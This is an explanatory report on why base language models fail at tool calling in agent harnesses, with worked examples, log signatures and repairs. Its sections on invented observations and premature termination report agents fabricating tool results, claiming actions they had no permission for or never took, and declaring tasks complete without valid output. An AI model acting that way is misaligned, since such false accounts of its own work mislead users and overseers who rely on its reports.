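# Why language models without instruction tuning fail at agentic tool use, and what fine-tuning on trajectories repairs

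## The tool-calling loop and what it requires of a model

A language model agent is a program in which a language model's text can trigger actions, such as a web search, a database query or a change to a file. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and an ordinary program called the agent harness reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The cycle repeats until the task is over. People call this process tool calling, tool use or function calling.

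The tool-calling loop works only if the model writes its tool calls in a form the harness can parse. Models without instruction tuning often return nothing, answer in prose where a call was due, or leave a bracket open.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In English one token covers roughly three or four characters, according to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a guide to Alibaba's Qwen family of models. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Training uses the same set-up. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it adjusts the model to lower

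$$-\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which makes the token that really came next more probable. The formula has no term for questions, tools or users.

Qwen describes a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, of which 151,643 are pieces of text and three are control tokens that mark structure. One control token ends a document, one opens a turn in a conversation and one closes it. Pretraining packs many documents into one long sequence, with the end-of-document token after each. Most text-generation software, however, stops generating at a single designated token, which Qwen sets to the one that closes a turn.

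### Base models and what comes after them

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of a corpus, with no separate stage of instruction tuning. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, gave the name and the dates in office in two sentences and stopped. Both outputs contain the right name, but they differ in form and in where they end, and a harness depends mostly on those two properties.

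A base model's corpus may still contain instructions, or even trajectories, which are full records of an agent's work on a task: instructions, thoughts, tool calls, results and final answer. This material can enter during midtraining, a stage of training on selected data that developers often use to finish pretraining. The term "base" refers only to the training stages a model has been through, so it doesn't establish what was in the training data.

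Continued pretraining is further next-token training of an existing model on a new corpus, usually text from one domain such as medicine or law. The starting model may be a base model or a post-trained one, and readers need to know which when interpreting a result.

A post-trained model has had further training to follow instructions, hold a dialogue and, usually, call tools. The first step is normally supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses token by token. Lambert notes that SFT keeps the loss function of pretraining and changes the data. His book includes a small exercise that trains OLMo 2 1B, a base model, on instructions and responses. Before this training, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts briefly and stops where it should. Preference training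 and reinforcement learning usually follow SFT.

*Base model* can mean a model with no instruction tuning or whatever model a study started from. The *Tool Calling* documentation for vLLM, a program for running language models, at one point uses "the base model" for FunctionGemma, which Google built specifically for function calling and released in instruction-tuned form. Naming conventions also differ between developers. Meta adds a suffix to the instruction-tuned version, as in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the Qwen3 family adds "-Base" to the base models, so a plain Qwen3-8B is post-trained and can call tools as released. A paper that fine-tunes "the base model Qwen3-8B" has therefore most likely started from a model that could already call tools. From here on, *base model* means only a model with no instruction tuning, and *starting model* means the model a study had before its own training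 step, regardless of any earlier training.

### Chat templates

After post-training, a language model still works by predicting the next token. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that all such models continue a sequence of tokens, and that a chat is one more such sequence. Developers store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant, sometimes tool) and content. The chat template flattens this list, together with any tool definitions, into one sequence of tokens, with control tokens marking where one message ends and the next begins.

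Templates differ from model to model. Hugging Face compares two chat models derived from Mistral-7B. One wraps user messages in a pair of instruction markers, the other puts a role token before every message, and either model performs drastically worse with the other's markers. OpenAI warns in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* that a prompt in the wrong format will at minimum damage function calling in gpt-oss, its open-weight models.

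The chat template ends with the generation prompt, a few tokens that open the assistant's turn for the model to fill in. Without them, even a chat model may continue the user's message. Qwen says its "-Base" models have not learned the chat template, so the generation prompt is at best a weak cue for them.

### The ReAct loop

Most current agents descend from a scheme introduced in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step $t$, an agent has a context $c_t$, made up of all earlier observations and actions, and chooses an action $a_t$ from a set $A$ of things it can do in its environment. ReAct enlarges this set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is language. An element of $L$, called a thought, doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it joins the context, where it can influence the next choice. The result is a cycle of thought, action and observation. *SemaClaw* (2026),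 which describes a recent agent built on this cycle, says the cycle is valuable because it lets the agent correct itself. When an observation contradicts the agent's last thought, the agent can change its next one.

Yao and colleagues ran the original ReAct experiments on PaLM-540B, a very large Google model without instruction tuning, and did not train it further. The prompt held hand-written trajectories, six for the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA and three for the fact-checking benchmark FEVER. The actions were plain text, such as `search[entity]` or `finish[answer]`. Thoughts helped a little, raising accuracy from 25.7% to 27.4% on HotpotQA and from 58.9% to 60.9% on FEVER. So a base model can run the loop, at least if it is huge and has worked examples in its prompt. The smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct prompts than with any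 of the three simpler prompt styles. Yao and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples. When the smaller models were fine-tuned on 3,000 trajectories, ReAct became the best of the four methods.

### One weather lookup, token by token

Newer harnesses mostly use tags and JSON, a text notation for structured data, instead of bracketed commands. A small example from Hugging Face's *Tool use* shows the whole cycle. The thought and the wording of the tool definition are added here, and the layout follows Qwen's format for Qwen3.

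A user asks for the current temperature in Paris. The developer has supplied one tool and an instruction to answer in the local unit. The template begins with a system turn that contains a turn-opening token, the role name, the instruction, and then the tool definition between a pair of tags.

```
{"name": "get_current_temperature",
 "description": "Current temperature in a city",
 "parameters": {"type": "object",
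    "properties": {"location": {"type": "string"},
                   "unit": {"enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}},
    "required": ["location", "unit"]}}
```

After the definition, the template adds a sentence or two on how to call a tool (a JSON object with a name and arguments, inside tool-call tags) and closes the turn. The user's question follows in its own turn, and the generation prompt comes last. All of this is input the model receives before it generates its first token.

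Now it writes. Between thinking tags comes a thought: the user wants a current reading, France uses Celsius, the temperature tool fits. Then an opening tool-call tag, and the call:

```
{"name": "get_current_temperature",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

A closing tool-call tag follows, then the control token that ends the turn. The user mentioned neither France nor Celsius, so the model had to infer both.

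The inference software stops generating at the end-of-turn token. A parser searches the output for the tool-call tags and reads the text between them as JSON. The harness looks up the function named in the JSON, runs it with the given arguments and gets back 22. It appends this number to the conversation as the observation. Qwen3's template places it between response tags in a user turn, while other templates have a separate tool role. The harness then adds a new generation prompt and runs the model again on the whole text. This time the model writes "The temperature in Paris, France right now is 22°C." and ends its turn. The parser finds no call, so the harness shows the sentence to the user and exits the loop.

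Each of these steps has variants that can cause mistakes, either by a model or by a person comparing two models. For example, some harnesses don't keep the full record. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models should use tools, most of the open models received the tool's output as a new message after their own call, but Google's Gemma received a rebuilt prompt containing the question and the result. For long tasks, the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent benchmark, checks the length of the context after every tool result and compacts it if it exceeds a threshold.

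Text-only ReAct harnesses have no control token to mark where generation should stop, so they halt at a stop string, typically the label that introduces an observation. Without the stop string, the model will continue the pattern and invent the observation. Qwen's *Function Calling* advises against stop strings for models that reason at length, since the string may appear in the middle of a thought.

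Parsers are specific to a model family. vLLM lists more than a dozen, and the formats have little in common. Qwen2.5 writes JSON inside tags, while Olmo 3 writes Python-style calls, one per line, inside different tags. The Llama 3.2 models can write a Python list with no token marking its start or end. In its default mode, vLLM lets the model write freely, then tries to extract calls from the raw text, so it can't extract a correct call written in the wrong family's format.

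### How the harness decides that the task is over

Yao and colleagues gave the model an explicit action for finishing. Many harnesses now use a simpler rule, in which a reply without a tool call ends the task. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies this rule to robots and notes that coding agents use it too. Lambert shows much the same loop in a few lines of Python, which return the response's text if it has no tool calls.

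The rule is convenient, but it means that any reply without a tool call ends the task. If the model had answered the Paris question with "I'll look that up for you" and ended its turn there, the harness would have delivered that as the final answer. A garbled call can also end the task. vLLM's skeleton for new parsers returns the whole output as ordinary text, with an empty list of calls. If a parser falls back on this when it can't read a call, the harness treats the broken request as a final answer. Some harnesses instead let the model try again. *From Prompt to Harness* (2026), for example, builds a small programming agent in which a call that the harness rejects still produces an observation.

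The gpt-oss format uses separate stop tokens for tool calls and completed answers (OpenAI, 2025). A harness can therefore tell from the token which of the two the model produced, but not whether it was the right one to produce.

Harnesses also set limits to stop runs that haven't ended in other ways. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), an agent that hands logic problems to a solver, allows ten turns. Its harness labels a run a success if the model replies without a tool call or gives an explicit finish signal, and a timeout if it reaches the limit. The label records only how the loop ended, so a run labeled a success can still have a wrong answer. In *MANTA* (2026), a system of several cooperating agents, the harness responds to an exhausted budget, a timeout or an empty reply by running the model once more without tools and telling it to give its best answer from the evidence so far. It also records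 why it stopped, because the forced answer would otherwise hide the fact that the model had returned an empty reply.

### What every turn must get right

The weather example looks trivial, and yet the model had to satisfy seven requirements to get through it.

1. **Produce text.** Something usable has to come before the token that ends the turn.
2. **Decide correctly whether to call.** The current temperature in Paris needs a tool. The capital of France does not.
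3. **Name a real tool.** The definition offers `get_current_temperature`, and a call to `get_weather` would find nothing to run.
4. **Write valid arguments.** They must parse as JSON, include both required fields and use a permitted unit. In Qwen's format they must also form an object; a string that contains the same JSON is wrong.
5. **Close every structure.** This covers quotation marks, brackets, the tool-call tag and the thinking block.
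6. **Stop in time.** The turn should end straight after the call, before the model makes up a temperature of its own or runs into the length limit.
7. **End the task only when it is done.** A reply without a call is right after the 22 has come back, and wrong before.

A program can check most of this list and enforce some of it while the model is writing. But the decisions in items 2 and 7 depend on the task, as does part of item 4, since "Paris, Texas" would also have been a valid argument. vLLM's enforcement guarantees a call that will parse, "not a high-quality one".

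Small error rates also compound over a long task. If a model meets each of the seven requirements 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes a turn without error about 93% of the time and ten turns in a row about 49% of the time. A model that looks nearly reliable on single calls can therefore fail about half of its ten-turn tasks. Real errors are surely not independent, though, and a harness that reports bad calls back to the model will let it correct some of them.

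## Identifying each kind of failure in the logs

The error message a user sees is a poor guide to what the model did, because different harnesses turn the same output into different symptoms. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) analyzed 255 bug reports from four agent projects. In each, the failure depended on both a particular model output and how the harness handled it. When a model gave a tool an unexpected argument, the most common result was a crash in LangChain, a retry loop in Gemini-CLI, and a raw Python error shown to the user in CrewAI.

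Diagnosis starts with the raw record. For every turn, the log should include the prompt exactly as the server received it, the output with its control tokens visible, the number of tokens generated, and the reason generation stopped. It should also include a dispatch record of the tools the harness actually ran, with their arguments and results. For the whole run, it should include the reason the loop ended.

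Language models are poor at diagnosing failures from these logs. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 303 trajectories with known, injected failures. Given a list of failure types and the full trajectory, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 named the right type about 18% to 21% of the time and the exact step less than 4% of the time. A staged method that checked for each failure type separately got the type right in 42% to 46% of cases. Most of the failures below leave traces that a few lines of ordinary code can find, so it makes sense to apply rules first and use a model as judge for the remainder.

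The tests run in a fixed order, and each turn takes the label of the first test it fails. An output with no text can't contain a call, and a call that doesn't parse has no tool name to look up. The tests for repetition and early stopping come last because they apply to a whole run. A run may contain several failures, and Bi and colleagues note that strong agents can repair their early mistakes, so the best label for a run is the failure it never recovered from, which may not be the first one in the log.

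### Infrastructure faults

```
status: 429 (too many requests)   output: (none)   tokens generated: 0
```

If the harness drops the status code, this entry looks just like one from a model that ended its turn immediately. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, had this problem at NVIDIA while testing which base models would make good coding agents. Their servers limited the number of simultaneous requests. Above that limit, the retries ran out, the request returned nothing, and the harness saved whatever patch existed at that point, as if the model had tried and failed. One model scored zero in these conditions and 0.347 on a clean rerun. The error grew with the share of requests the servers refused, so the fault could also change the ranking of models.

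Restarting the evaluation would not have helped, because the software skipped every task that already had a result file, even an empty one. Yu and colleagues deleted the empty files and kept later runs below the limit. In their logs, they also distinguished test suites that couldn't run from patches that failed the tests.

A harness setting can do similar damage without producing an error. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that extracts values from technical datasheets. With a Qwen model, the agent returned correct values but made no tool calls. The developers had set a parameter that forced the answer into a JSON schema. For Anthropic's models, the parameter affected only the final turn, but the server running Qwen applied it from the first token, which blocked the token that opens a tool call. The model could only fill in the schema, and it fabricated the source text. The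 problem was visible in the dispatch record but not in the accuracy score. The developers removed the parameter and had the model submit its answer through a tool call.

Two controls catch most faults of this kind: passing a correct, hand-written call through the parser, and running a post-trained model from the same family through the same server and harness. The server has to be the same because, in the datasheet case, a Claude model would have passed even with the faulty setting in place.

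The count to record is infrastructure errors per request. Leave the affected runs out of every other count.

### Empty output

```
output: (end-of-turn token)   tokens generated: 1
```

In an empty response, the server worked, but the model's first token ended the turn. Many harnesses deliver this as a blank answer. Chen and colleagues found 12 bug reports about empty responses. Five described an error message, four a crash and three no visible sign. Gemini-CLI used to silently drop the user's latest prompt and carry on. It now retries, and reports an error if every retry fails. Its empty responses often followed a tool call that loaded many files into the context, so prompt length is worth checking.

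Empty outputs are best recorded as a share of all turns. They need to be counted in the raw output because some harnesses remove the thinking block before logging, which would make a model that used its whole token budget on thinking appear to have written nothing.

An *empty patch* is a coding run that ends with no change submitted, though the model may have written thousands of words and made dozens of valid calls. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and counted empty patches in 23% of runs with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and 35% with MiMo-V2.5-Base. The MiMo model often kept exploring the code without making an effective edit. Empty patches are best counted per run, alongside the number of edits made.

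*MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether agents follow the procedures in a manual, uses "empty" in another sense. Its "empty traces" are replies in ordinary prose with no tool call, which count as missing calls in this report. They made up 21% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures on airline cabin safety.

### Missing call

```
I'll look that up for you. (end-of-turn token)
```

Most harnesses take a sentence with no tool call as the final answer, but one that expects the ReAct format may report a parsing error, even though there is no call to parse. In the most discussed report in Chen and colleagues' collection, a LangChain user was using Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned Google model. The model replied "Assistant, how can I help you today?", and LangChain stopped and reported that it could not parse the output.

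The rate of missing calls is the share of turns that needed a tool call but contained none. Measuring it requires tasks that clearly need a tool. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) includes 750 of these, in which the tool returns a value that contradicts what a model would probably remember, so the model can't answer correctly from memory. Another 250 tasks need no tool and test whether models call one anyway. The paper's "Tool-Skip" label covers every response without a valid executed call, whether the model wrote prose or a broken call. Separating the two is better for repair, because a more tolerant parser can recover a broken call but can't extract a call from prose.

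Soni ran 22 models and excluded three from the ranking, for reasons that show how hard this count can be to interpret. Two of them, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no clean tool calls on the tasks that required one. They often answered as though they had, writing "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible figures. The trace for glm-4-9b contained no calls, so Soni attributes the failure to the model. For mistral-7b, the parser may have lost some calls, so Soni uses the run only as an illustration. The third, deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b, produced invalid raw tokens because of a mismatch in the chat template or in the step that turns tokens back into text, so its score would have reflected a software problem rather than the model's ability.

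Counting missing calls per turn will miss one common variant. In *MANTRA*, 76% of failed checks came from a required call that the agent never made, but the agent had usually called something else. It tended to skip the lookups that the manual requires first and go straight to the action that changes a record. A second count, of the required calls missing from each task, catches these failures.

### Malformed call

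```
{"name": "get_current_temperature",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "cel
```

The stop reason should be the first thing to check. If generation stopped at the length limit, the model may have been writing a valid call when it was cut off. When Yu and colleagues allowed 512 tokens per turn, 95% of one set of generations hit the limit and broke off mid-command. Doubling the limit raised the share of readable turns from 68% to 80%.

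Other calls are complete but in a form the harness doesn't accept. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) describes a case with Qwen3-32B, a post-trained model. The harness accepted only JSON objects with a single key. The model picked the right action but put its analysis and plan in the same object, so the harness rejected the whole object.

A speaker label copied from the prompt can also make a parser reject a correct call. If the model answers the Paris question correctly but writes `Assistant:` before the call, a parser that expects JSON from the first character will fail. Removing the label and parsing the rest shows whether the label is the only problem. LangChain's developers adopted this as a fix when models kept writing `SQLQuery:` before otherwise usable database queries. Often, though, no call follows the label. Yu and colleagues ended their prompts to a base model with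 a system instruction to make one edit, followed by a label introducing a tool call. Of the outputs that failed to parse, 79% repeated the instruction as another `System:` block, so they contained no action to extract.

Harnesses vary widely in how they handle output they can't read. Chen and colleagues collected 49 reports of output that didn't match the expected template. The result was a crash in 21 of them, a silent error in 19, an error message in seven and a retry loop in two. Yu and colleagues made their harness raise an error for any unreadable turn. If it had passed on an empty action instead, the agent program would have treated the task as finished, and a formatting failure would have looked like a failed attempt at the problem.

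The measure here is the valid-call rate, the share of attempted calls that the harness can parse and execute. It excludes missing calls, so a model that attempts one call in a hundred turns and gets it right scores 100%. For that reason, it should always appear beside the missing-call count. It also helps to measure parsing and execution separately. In an early checkpoint of Qin and colleagues' own base model, 89% of turns were parsable, but valid tool calls stood at only 80%.

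Some of that gap can come from arguments that are readable but wrong, such as a unit of "kelvin" in the weather example. Even then, the harness may be at fault. One Gemini-CLI user found text missing from commit messages in which the model had used backticks, which are legitimate there. The harness had passed the messages through a command shell, which tried to execute the words between the backticks.

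### Call to a tool that does not exist

```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris"}}
```

A call to an invented tool parses, but the harness has no tool by that name to run. Chen and colleagues found 11 reports of invented tool or argument names, of which six ended in a crash and three in an error message.

Unknown names can be measured as a share of parsed calls, with tool names and argument names counted separately. An unknown name can be attributed to the model only if the correct name appears in the prompt that the server received. Checking the developer's configuration file is not enough, because a chat template without support for tools can leave the definitions out of the prompt, and the model then generates calls without them.

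### Observations invented by the model

```
{"name": "get_current_temperature",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}}
Tool Result: 18
It is 18°C in Paris.
```

The call is valid, but the model went on to write the tool's reply and its own answer. If no stop string ends the output before the invented reply, the harness may run the call and add the real reading of 22 to a context that already contains the false 18. Or it may fail to detect the call and deliver the false answer.

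Base models often invent tool results or user turns, since the continuation of a transcript is more transcript. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, 48% of a base model's outputs were prose where a call was due, and 56% of those (about 27% of all outputs) contained an invented `Tool Result:` or `User:` turn. With the order of tests given here, these outputs count as missing calls and get a second mark for the invented turn.

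Post-trained models tend to fabricate tool use more fluently than base models. A CrewAI agent returned what looked like web search results, but the search tool had never run. A Codex agent described opening a browser's developer tools and inspecting network traffic, but it had no permission to use those tools and no matching tool call was on record. In 18 of the 20 reports of fabrication that Chen and colleagues found, the fabrication produced no error.

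To find invented tool results, an evaluator can count outputs in which the model itself generated the observation marker, and claimed results with no matching entry in the dispatch record. Invented details added after a real call are a different problem, because the loop worked but the final answer misreported the result. Soni found such details in at most 2.4% of the tool-required tasks for any ranked model.

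### Repeated actions

```
{"name": "get_current_temperature", "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France"}}
   error: missing required argument "unit"
{"name": "get_current_temperature", "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France"}}
```

Many harnesses let the model keep repeating an action until it reaches the step limit. The harness built by Qin and colleagues suppresses the repeated action and adds a hint to try something else, then ends the run if the repetition resumes.

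A model that repeats a failed call may be copying the call from its context, although the usual explanation is that it didn't understand the error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this on six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. With the failed call and its error in the context, the models' most likely output was an exact copy of the failed call on 19% of items, up from 0% before the failure. Most of the increase came from the presence of the call's text, and the error message made little difference. Exact copies disappeared when the harness replaced the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong. Deleting the attempt made repetition worse, because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. These models are very small, and the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

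Repetition can be measured as the share of calls that duplicate an earlier call in the same run, with a note of whether the earlier call had failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 12% for GPT-OSS-120B, a post-trained model, on the diagnosis of computer outages. Across models, most of the repeats were failed calls tried again unchanged. But repetition alone doesn't prove that a run went wrong, since an agent may have a good reason to check a server twice. For Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in well over half of the successful runs and well over half of the failed ones.

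A model can also repeat text within a single output, which is more a decoding problem than an agent problem. QwQ-32B did this in 34 of Soni's 1,000 tasks when it always chose the most probable token, and in 22 when it sampled with some randomness.

### Premature termination

```
The temperature in Paris, France right now is 22°C. (end-of-turn token)
```

This ending was correct in the original example, but if the user had asked about Paris and Rome, the same output would be a premature termination. Nothing in the text distinguishes the two cases, so this test needs a list of what the task required. The harness may well log both as successes.

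Some runs end in more obvious failures. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Qwen3-32B found a file missing on its first step, never tried the fallback steps in its instructions, and by turn 10 declared the task complete with no valid output. Qin and colleagues saw base models submit before editing any files. Their harness rejects the first such submission with a one-line hint and accepts a second as an empty patch.

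Current post-trained models stop early too. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) measured how often agents stopped before doing an investigation that the task required. GPT-5.6's rate was 29.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 35.4% in Inspect, another harness. A base model that stops early may therefore share this fault with fully trained models.

The harness can also cause this failure. In one Codex report, the harness summarized a long context and left out the edits already made. The agent then drew up a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user. The prompt for the last turn shows whether the model still had the information it needed to continue.

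Premature termination is best measured as a share of runs, with a separate tally of how runs ended: final answer, explicit submission, step limit, repetition or error. A run that hit the step limit didn't stop early, whatever its score.

### From symptom to first repair

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) groups the changes one can make around a model into changes to its context, its tools and its loop. Most of the repairs below fall into these groups, and the rest are changes to the server. None involves training, so all are quick to try and easy to undo.

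| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tokens returned, often on many tasks at once | Rate limit, timeout or server error | Status codes; a rerun under light load | Send fewer requests at a time, delete the empty results and rerun |
| Fluent answers but no calls on any task | Output schema that blocks calls, or the wrong parser | Raw output; a post-trained model of the same family on the same server | Remove the schema or change the parser |
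| Only an end-of-turn token | Model ends the turn at once; wrong template or overlong prompt | Token count; the prompt as the server received it | Correct the template or shorten the prompt |
| Prose where a call was due | Model continues the text instead of acting | No call in the raw output or the dispatch record | Begin the model's turn with the opening of a call |
| Call breaks off in the middle | Token limit | Stop reason | Raise the limit |
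| Complete call that the parser rejects | Wrong format, extra keys or a copied speaker label | Remove the label and parse by hand | Use the matching parser and strip known labels |
| Unknown tool name | Definitions missing from the prompt, or a guess by the model | Search the prompt for the correct name | Restore the definitions; return the valid names as an error |
| Tool result inside the model's own output | No stop string, or fabrication | Compare with the dispatch record | Add a stop string in text-based harnesses |
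| Same call again after an error | Model copies the failed call from its context | Compare arguments with the earlier call | Replace the failed call with a description of the error |
| Run ends with work outstanding | Wrong decision by the model, or lost context | Task requirements; the last prompt | Refuse the first early ending and give a short hint |
| Empty patch | Early submission, no edits made, or a lost request | Number of edits; how the run ended | Rerun if a request failed; otherwise ask for an edit before submission |

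## Why pretraining alone leaves these gaps

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the most likely continuation of a text, but a harness needs a continuation that its parser can read and that suits the task. The most likely continuation meets both requirements when the corpus contains plenty of text resembling agent transcripts. Otherwise it often doesn't, and this accounts for most of the failures in the logs. Researchers have measured some of the causes directly and only inferred others.

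### Empty output

Every document in the corpus ends with an end token, so a base model learns to predict that token wherever a text looks finished. An agent's prompt can look finished because it closes with a complete question and a header for the assistant's turn. If the corpus contained few such headers, the model has little basis for predicting what follows them and is fairly likely to predict the end token.

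Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, came across a related case while comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The base models often gave empty responses to coding prompts that ended with a closing code fence, the three backticks after a block of code. They attribute this to the training data, where a closed code block often comes at the end of a document. They removed the trailing fences to get responses, and do not report how often the failure occurred.

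Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, searched for the single most probable complete output for each of 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA-7B, a base model, that output was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. These figures don't measure how often the models return nothing when sampled, because the most probable single output can still have a low probability.

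An empty output can be the most probable single output and still be rare, so the 70.7% figure doesn't mean that LLaMA-7B returned nothing that often. Suppose the end token has a probability of 1% at the start of the answer, and 1,000 equally probable answers share the other 99%. Each answer has a probability of about 0.1%, so the empty output is ten times as probable as any one of them, but sampling produces it only about once in 100 attempts. Software that always picks the most probable next token returns nothing only if the end token is more probable than every other first token.

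The drop after fine-tuning could also have two causes, since the end token may have become less probable or the answers may have concentrated on fewer wordings. Cheng and colleagues measured this concentration on coding prompts, where Gemma-3-12B's effective number of choices per token fell from 3.9 in the base version to 1.04 in the tuned one. Neither study compares the same prompt with and without an assistant header, so the header's own contribution is only inferred.

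### Missing call

Most text that contains a question continues in prose. When Cheng and colleagues asked base models for a creative solution to an overworked student's problem, Llama-3.1-8B added another question about the student, and Gemma-3-12B added marking criteria. Both are sensible ways to continue a worksheet. A base model will write continuations like these instead of a tool call unless its training corpus or the prompt has made calls likely.

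Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, measured this disadvantage in two small Spanish-language cybersecurity models that share an architecture, tokenizer and control tokens. VectraYX-600M had one pretraining phase, on a mixture that was about 65% code and technical text and only 0.1% instructions. VectraYX-1B had a mostly web-based curriculum followed by about 6 billion tokens of dedicated tool training, so it isn't strictly a base model. Given six prompts from its own training examples, the smaller model wrote a well-formed call for all six. The larger model, also given prompts from its own training examples, wrote none at any checkpoint. It gave the tool-call token a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 where a call should have begun.

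The probability that the larger model assigned to the token fell by nearly six orders of magnitude over 12,000 steps of training on web-heavy text. This is direct evidence that a corpus can make tool calls improbable, at least in models of this size. Comparing the two models gives weaker evidence that code helps, because they also differ in size and in the amount and order of their training.

A model can call tools often without judging well when a call is needed. On prompts that mentioned a software vulnerability or a shell command but needed no tool, VectraYX-600M called one 91% of the time. Santillana concludes that the model has a high base rate of calls and doesn't adjust it to the context.

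Even after post-training, whether a model calls a tool depends heavily on its prompt. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traced Qwen3-8B's tendency to call tools mainly to the part of the prompt that sets out the call format. Removing that part nearly eliminated calls. When the prompt contained only that part, the probability of a call approached one, even for requests that asked only for analysis. With the full prompt, the average probability was 0.85 for neutral requests and 0.004 for requests for analysis. *ASA* (2026) found that changing the internal activations of another post-trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could also shift this probability.

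### Malformed call

Once a model has started a call, it has to get every structural character right, sometimes over hundreds of tokens. The weather lookup is an easy case. Writing a file is harder, because JSON requires a backslash before every quotation mark inside a string and a special code for every line break. A call that writes one line of Python looks like this:

```
{"name": "write_file",
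 "arguments": {"path": "hi.py", "content": "print(\"Hello\")\n"}}
```

Some formats store the arguments as a string that itself contains JSON, so the model has to escape everything twice:

```
{"name": "write_file",
 "arguments": "{\"path\": \"hi.py\", \"content\": \"print(\\\"Hello\\\")\\n\"}"}
```

Ordinary Python files contain plain quotation marks. When a model writes a file inside a quoted string in a tool call, a plain quotation mark may still be the most likely next token, but it would end the string early and break the call. The model must also return to the outer structure after a long stretch of code and close each bracket and tag in the right order. Suppose it gets each structural character right 99.9% of the time. A call with 20 of them would then be valid about 98% of the time, and a long file edit with 500 of them about 61%.

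This account is an inference from the rules of the format, but two observations fit it. When Yu and colleagues scored base models on recorded tool calls, they left nested argument strings as they were, because unpacking them would have made the calls artificially easy to predict. Qin and colleagues found that base models solved far fewer tasks when the whole interaction was in JSON than when it combined Markdown with tags. However, the models may have done worse with JSON because they are less familiar with JSON transcripts, regardless of how hard escaping is. A direct test would be to sort a base model's broken calls by the character at which the parser failed.

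### Invented observations

The pretraining loss covers every token of a document, regardless of who wrote it. In an agent transcript, a tool call is followed by its result, so a model trained on such transcripts learns to predict both. Nothing in this training teaches the model to write only the agent's turns. Lambert explains that a base model keeps generating until it produces the end token or fills its context window. After a tool call, it therefore tends to write the result itself.

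Yu and colleagues found invented turns in about 27% of one base model's outputs, which shows that the behavior is common. The evidence for its cause is less direct. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models from the Pythia, OLMo and Llama families to complete lists of facts. The models often kept writing after the list was complete. Some started a new list on another topic, and others continued the same passage until they reached their token limit.

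In the same study, Pythia base models never declined when prompted for the works of manga artists who don't exist. They repeated themselves or made up titles, and the share of made-up answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. A missing tool result similarly leaves a base model without a true answer, so a larger model will probably make up a more convincing result.

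### Repeated actions

Repetition is the best measured of these mechanisms, though mostly in older models. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the probability of repeating a sentence rises almost every time the sentence recurs in the context. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found the same in OPT, a family of pretrained models from Meta. Even sentences made of random tokens rose from a probability near zero to almost one after enough repetitions.

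There are several explanations for why models repeat themselves. The research review in *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) notes that training corpora contain a lot of repetitive text, and that models may learn to copy from the context because it helps them predict. Ivgi and colleagues propose that models fall back on repetition when they lack the knowledge to continue. In their experiments, models with more parameters, more pretraining or instruction tuning repeated themselves less but fabricated more facts. Random sampling had a similar effect. This makes it a doubtful remedy for an agent, because an invented tool call may be harder to detect than a repeated one.

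In an agent's loop, unlike in these experiments, an observation separates each action from the next. In Qin and colleagues' analysis of 300 runs per model, repetition ended 3% of runs with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and 8% with MiMo-V2.5-Base. These figures understate the tendency because the harness ended a run only after a hint had failed to stop the repetition. Gumaan's experiments tied repeated calls to copying from the context, but they used small instruction-tuned models. For base models, the link between repeated sentences and repeated calls is plausible but inferred.

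### Premature termination

In a corpus, the end token marks the end of a text. Whether a task is finished depends on the files, the database or the user's request, and most documents don't show how these relate to where the text ends. A closing sentence such as "The bug is now fixed" makes an end token likely even if no one has fixed the bug.

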